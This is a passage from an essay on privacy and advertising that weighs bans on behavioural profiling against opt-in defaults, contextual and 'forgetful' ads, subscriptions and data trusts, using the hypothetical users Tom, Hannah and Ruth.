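A complete ban would take away Tom's bicycle ads without asking him. Uma Narayan's objection to overriding competent adults applies directly to such a ban. It also applies to the ban on sensitive categories, which hides an ad for opiate treatment from people still using opiates as well as from those who want to move on. Contextual ads work best when someone is searching for help, so a person still using opiates can find the treatment programme that way, but only after deciding to look.

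Supporters of a complete ban can reply that Tom's loss is small. In the experiment that replaced people's Facebook ads with somebody else's, participants clicked less but valued Facebook as much as before. Supporters can add that Tom's data helps companies make guesses about other people. Neither reply quite justifies a ban, because a less restrictive remedy gives nearly the same protection. If profiling were off until someone turned it on, Tom could opt in once and Hannah would not have to opt out. Apple's tracking question works roughly like this, and most people refused. This default would still need a rule against using predictions about people who had not agreed, since Tom's data would go on training the model.

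The case for a ban is much stronger for topics such as pregnancy loss, debt and addiction, where a mistake does serious harm and few people would ever want the ads, than for a topic such as bicycles.

Small advertisers would also lose. Wernerfelt and colleagues estimated what campaigns lose without data from outside Meta and found that small advertisers benefit most from that data. Unlike a large retailer, the workshop that makes bicycles for riders with one arm can't advertise on television and has no customer list of its own. The estimate compares campaigns that lost the data with rivals that kept it, so the damage might be smaller if every advertiser lost it and bids fell. It could also be larger, because a complete ban would remove Meta's own behavioural data too. Contextual ads would suit the workshop if there is a forum or a search term for adapted bicycles, but they would do little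 for a maker of unusual gifts that nobody searches for.

### Ads without a memory

Whether services can do without profiling depends largely on how much contextual ads earn. The estimates in the previous section range from a large loss to a small one. The experience of NPO, the Dutch public broadcaster, supports the smaller estimates. When it gave visitors a clear choice, about nine in ten refused tracking. In January 2020 it dropped tracking cookies and sold ads by the subject of each programme or page. It reported that its digital ad revenue was 62% higher that month than a year earlier, and 79% higher in February. Because NPO had also cut out the middlemen who used to take a share, the rise does not show that contextual ads are better than profiled ones, but it does show that a publisher with good programmes can do without profiles. A social network has less context to sell because its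 pages are mostly personal posts.

*Forgetful Advertising* (Rajendra-Nicolucci and Zuckerman, 2022) proposes an advertising system that stores no behavioural data. The system may target a person using anything it can learn from her current interaction with a website, including where she is, what she is looking for and what is on the page, but it may not use her earlier interactions.

If Ruth searches for prams at noon, an ad system that keeps no record of searches can show her a pram from a shop in her town. When she reads the news that evening, the system can't use that search to choose her ads. Likewise, if Hannah searches for a clinic, she may see an ad for one then, but not later because of that search. Users don't need a setting to turn off profiling because the system doesn't build profiles.

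Rajendra-Nicolucci and Zuckerman also argue on moral grounds that a system that predicts people's wishes from their past holds them to that past, for example by offering doughnuts to someone who is trying to diet. A forgetful system leaves the dieter free to decide each time. In Frankfurt's terms, it can still tempt him, but it keeps no record of which temptations have worked.

The rule's effect depends on when an interaction ends. A search is short, but a conversation with a chatbot can last an hour, and someone may watch two hundred TikTok videos without a pause. If all of that counts as one interaction, a system that forgets after each interaction could still build a detailed profile and use it until the person closed the app. The rule would need a limit, such as a few minutes or the current video. Forgetting also makes repetition harder to prevent, because the system has no record that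 it has already shown Ruth the same pram nine times, unless her own device keeps count.

Rajendra-Nicolucci and Zuckerman do not claim that their proposal would match the profits of tracking. They intend it for organisations whose values conflict with the ads they carry, such as the New York Times, whose series on threats to privacy ran on pages that tracked its readers. Adoption would be voluntary, so a forgetful service could start keeping records whenever it liked, and its protection would be about as secure as the founder's switch. But a service that had stored nothing would have no past searches to expose, whereas the founder might have kept years of records that a new owner could use.

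### Paying instead

When users pay for a subscription instead of seeing ads, a service has much less reason to predict what they will buy, but it may still profile them, as X's ad-free plan showed.

The more serious objection is that fees exclude the poor. After the O'Carroll settlement, Meta defended its ads for "enabling universal access to online services regardless of income". This argument deserves weight because advertising lets people contribute according to what their attention is worth to advertisers. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned $68.44 per user in the United States and Canada, about $23 a month, and about $5.50 per user in Asia and the Pacific, less than $2 a month. A single worldwide fee between the two would be too high for most people in Asia and too low to replace the American revenue. Regional prices would help, but rich countries have poor people too. Those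 who can afford to subscribe are also usually the ones advertisers pay most to reach, so each user who switches to a subscription reduces the advertising revenue that supports everyone else.

This is a good reason not to rely on subscriptions alone, but a much weaker defence of profiling, because contextual ads also keep a service free. To support its argument, Meta would need evidence that contextual ads could not fund its service, and it already runs a less personalised version in Europe at no charge.

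Contextual ads, however, don't address the capture of attention, because a company that earns money from each ad in its feed still has a reason to keep Ruth scrolling. Subscriptions weaken this incentive but don't remove it, since streaming services start the next episode automatically for people who pay. Addressing this would require separate rules on autoplay, endless feeds and the number of ads.

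### Someone to refuse on a person's behalf

People could also hand the whole task to a representative. Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence, in *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (2019), propose that people place their data rights in a trust, whose trustees would have a legal duty to act only in the members' interests. Trusts would have different policies. Hannah could join one that refuses all advertising based on health, and Tom could join one that accepts profiling in exchange for discounts. Members of a data cooperative would own the organisation and vote on its policy. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, lets its members decide which medical research projects may use their health data.

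A good trustee would largely solve the problem of understanding. It could read the terms, notice when a company moved data to a new system, and pay for audits that need hundreds of volunteers. It could also bargain, because a company that can ignore one user's threat to leave might not be able to ignore two million users objecting at once.

The main difficulty with data trusts is that no company has to negotiate with them. A trust can only use the rights its members already have. A trust with two million members could object on behalf of all of them, but companies could refuse unless the law gave each member an absolute right to object. Data trusts for advertising hardly exist so far, and it is not obvious who would pay for them. If members pay, the trust has the same problem as a subscription. If it takes a share of what companies pay for data, the trustees earn more when members agree to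 the use of their data.
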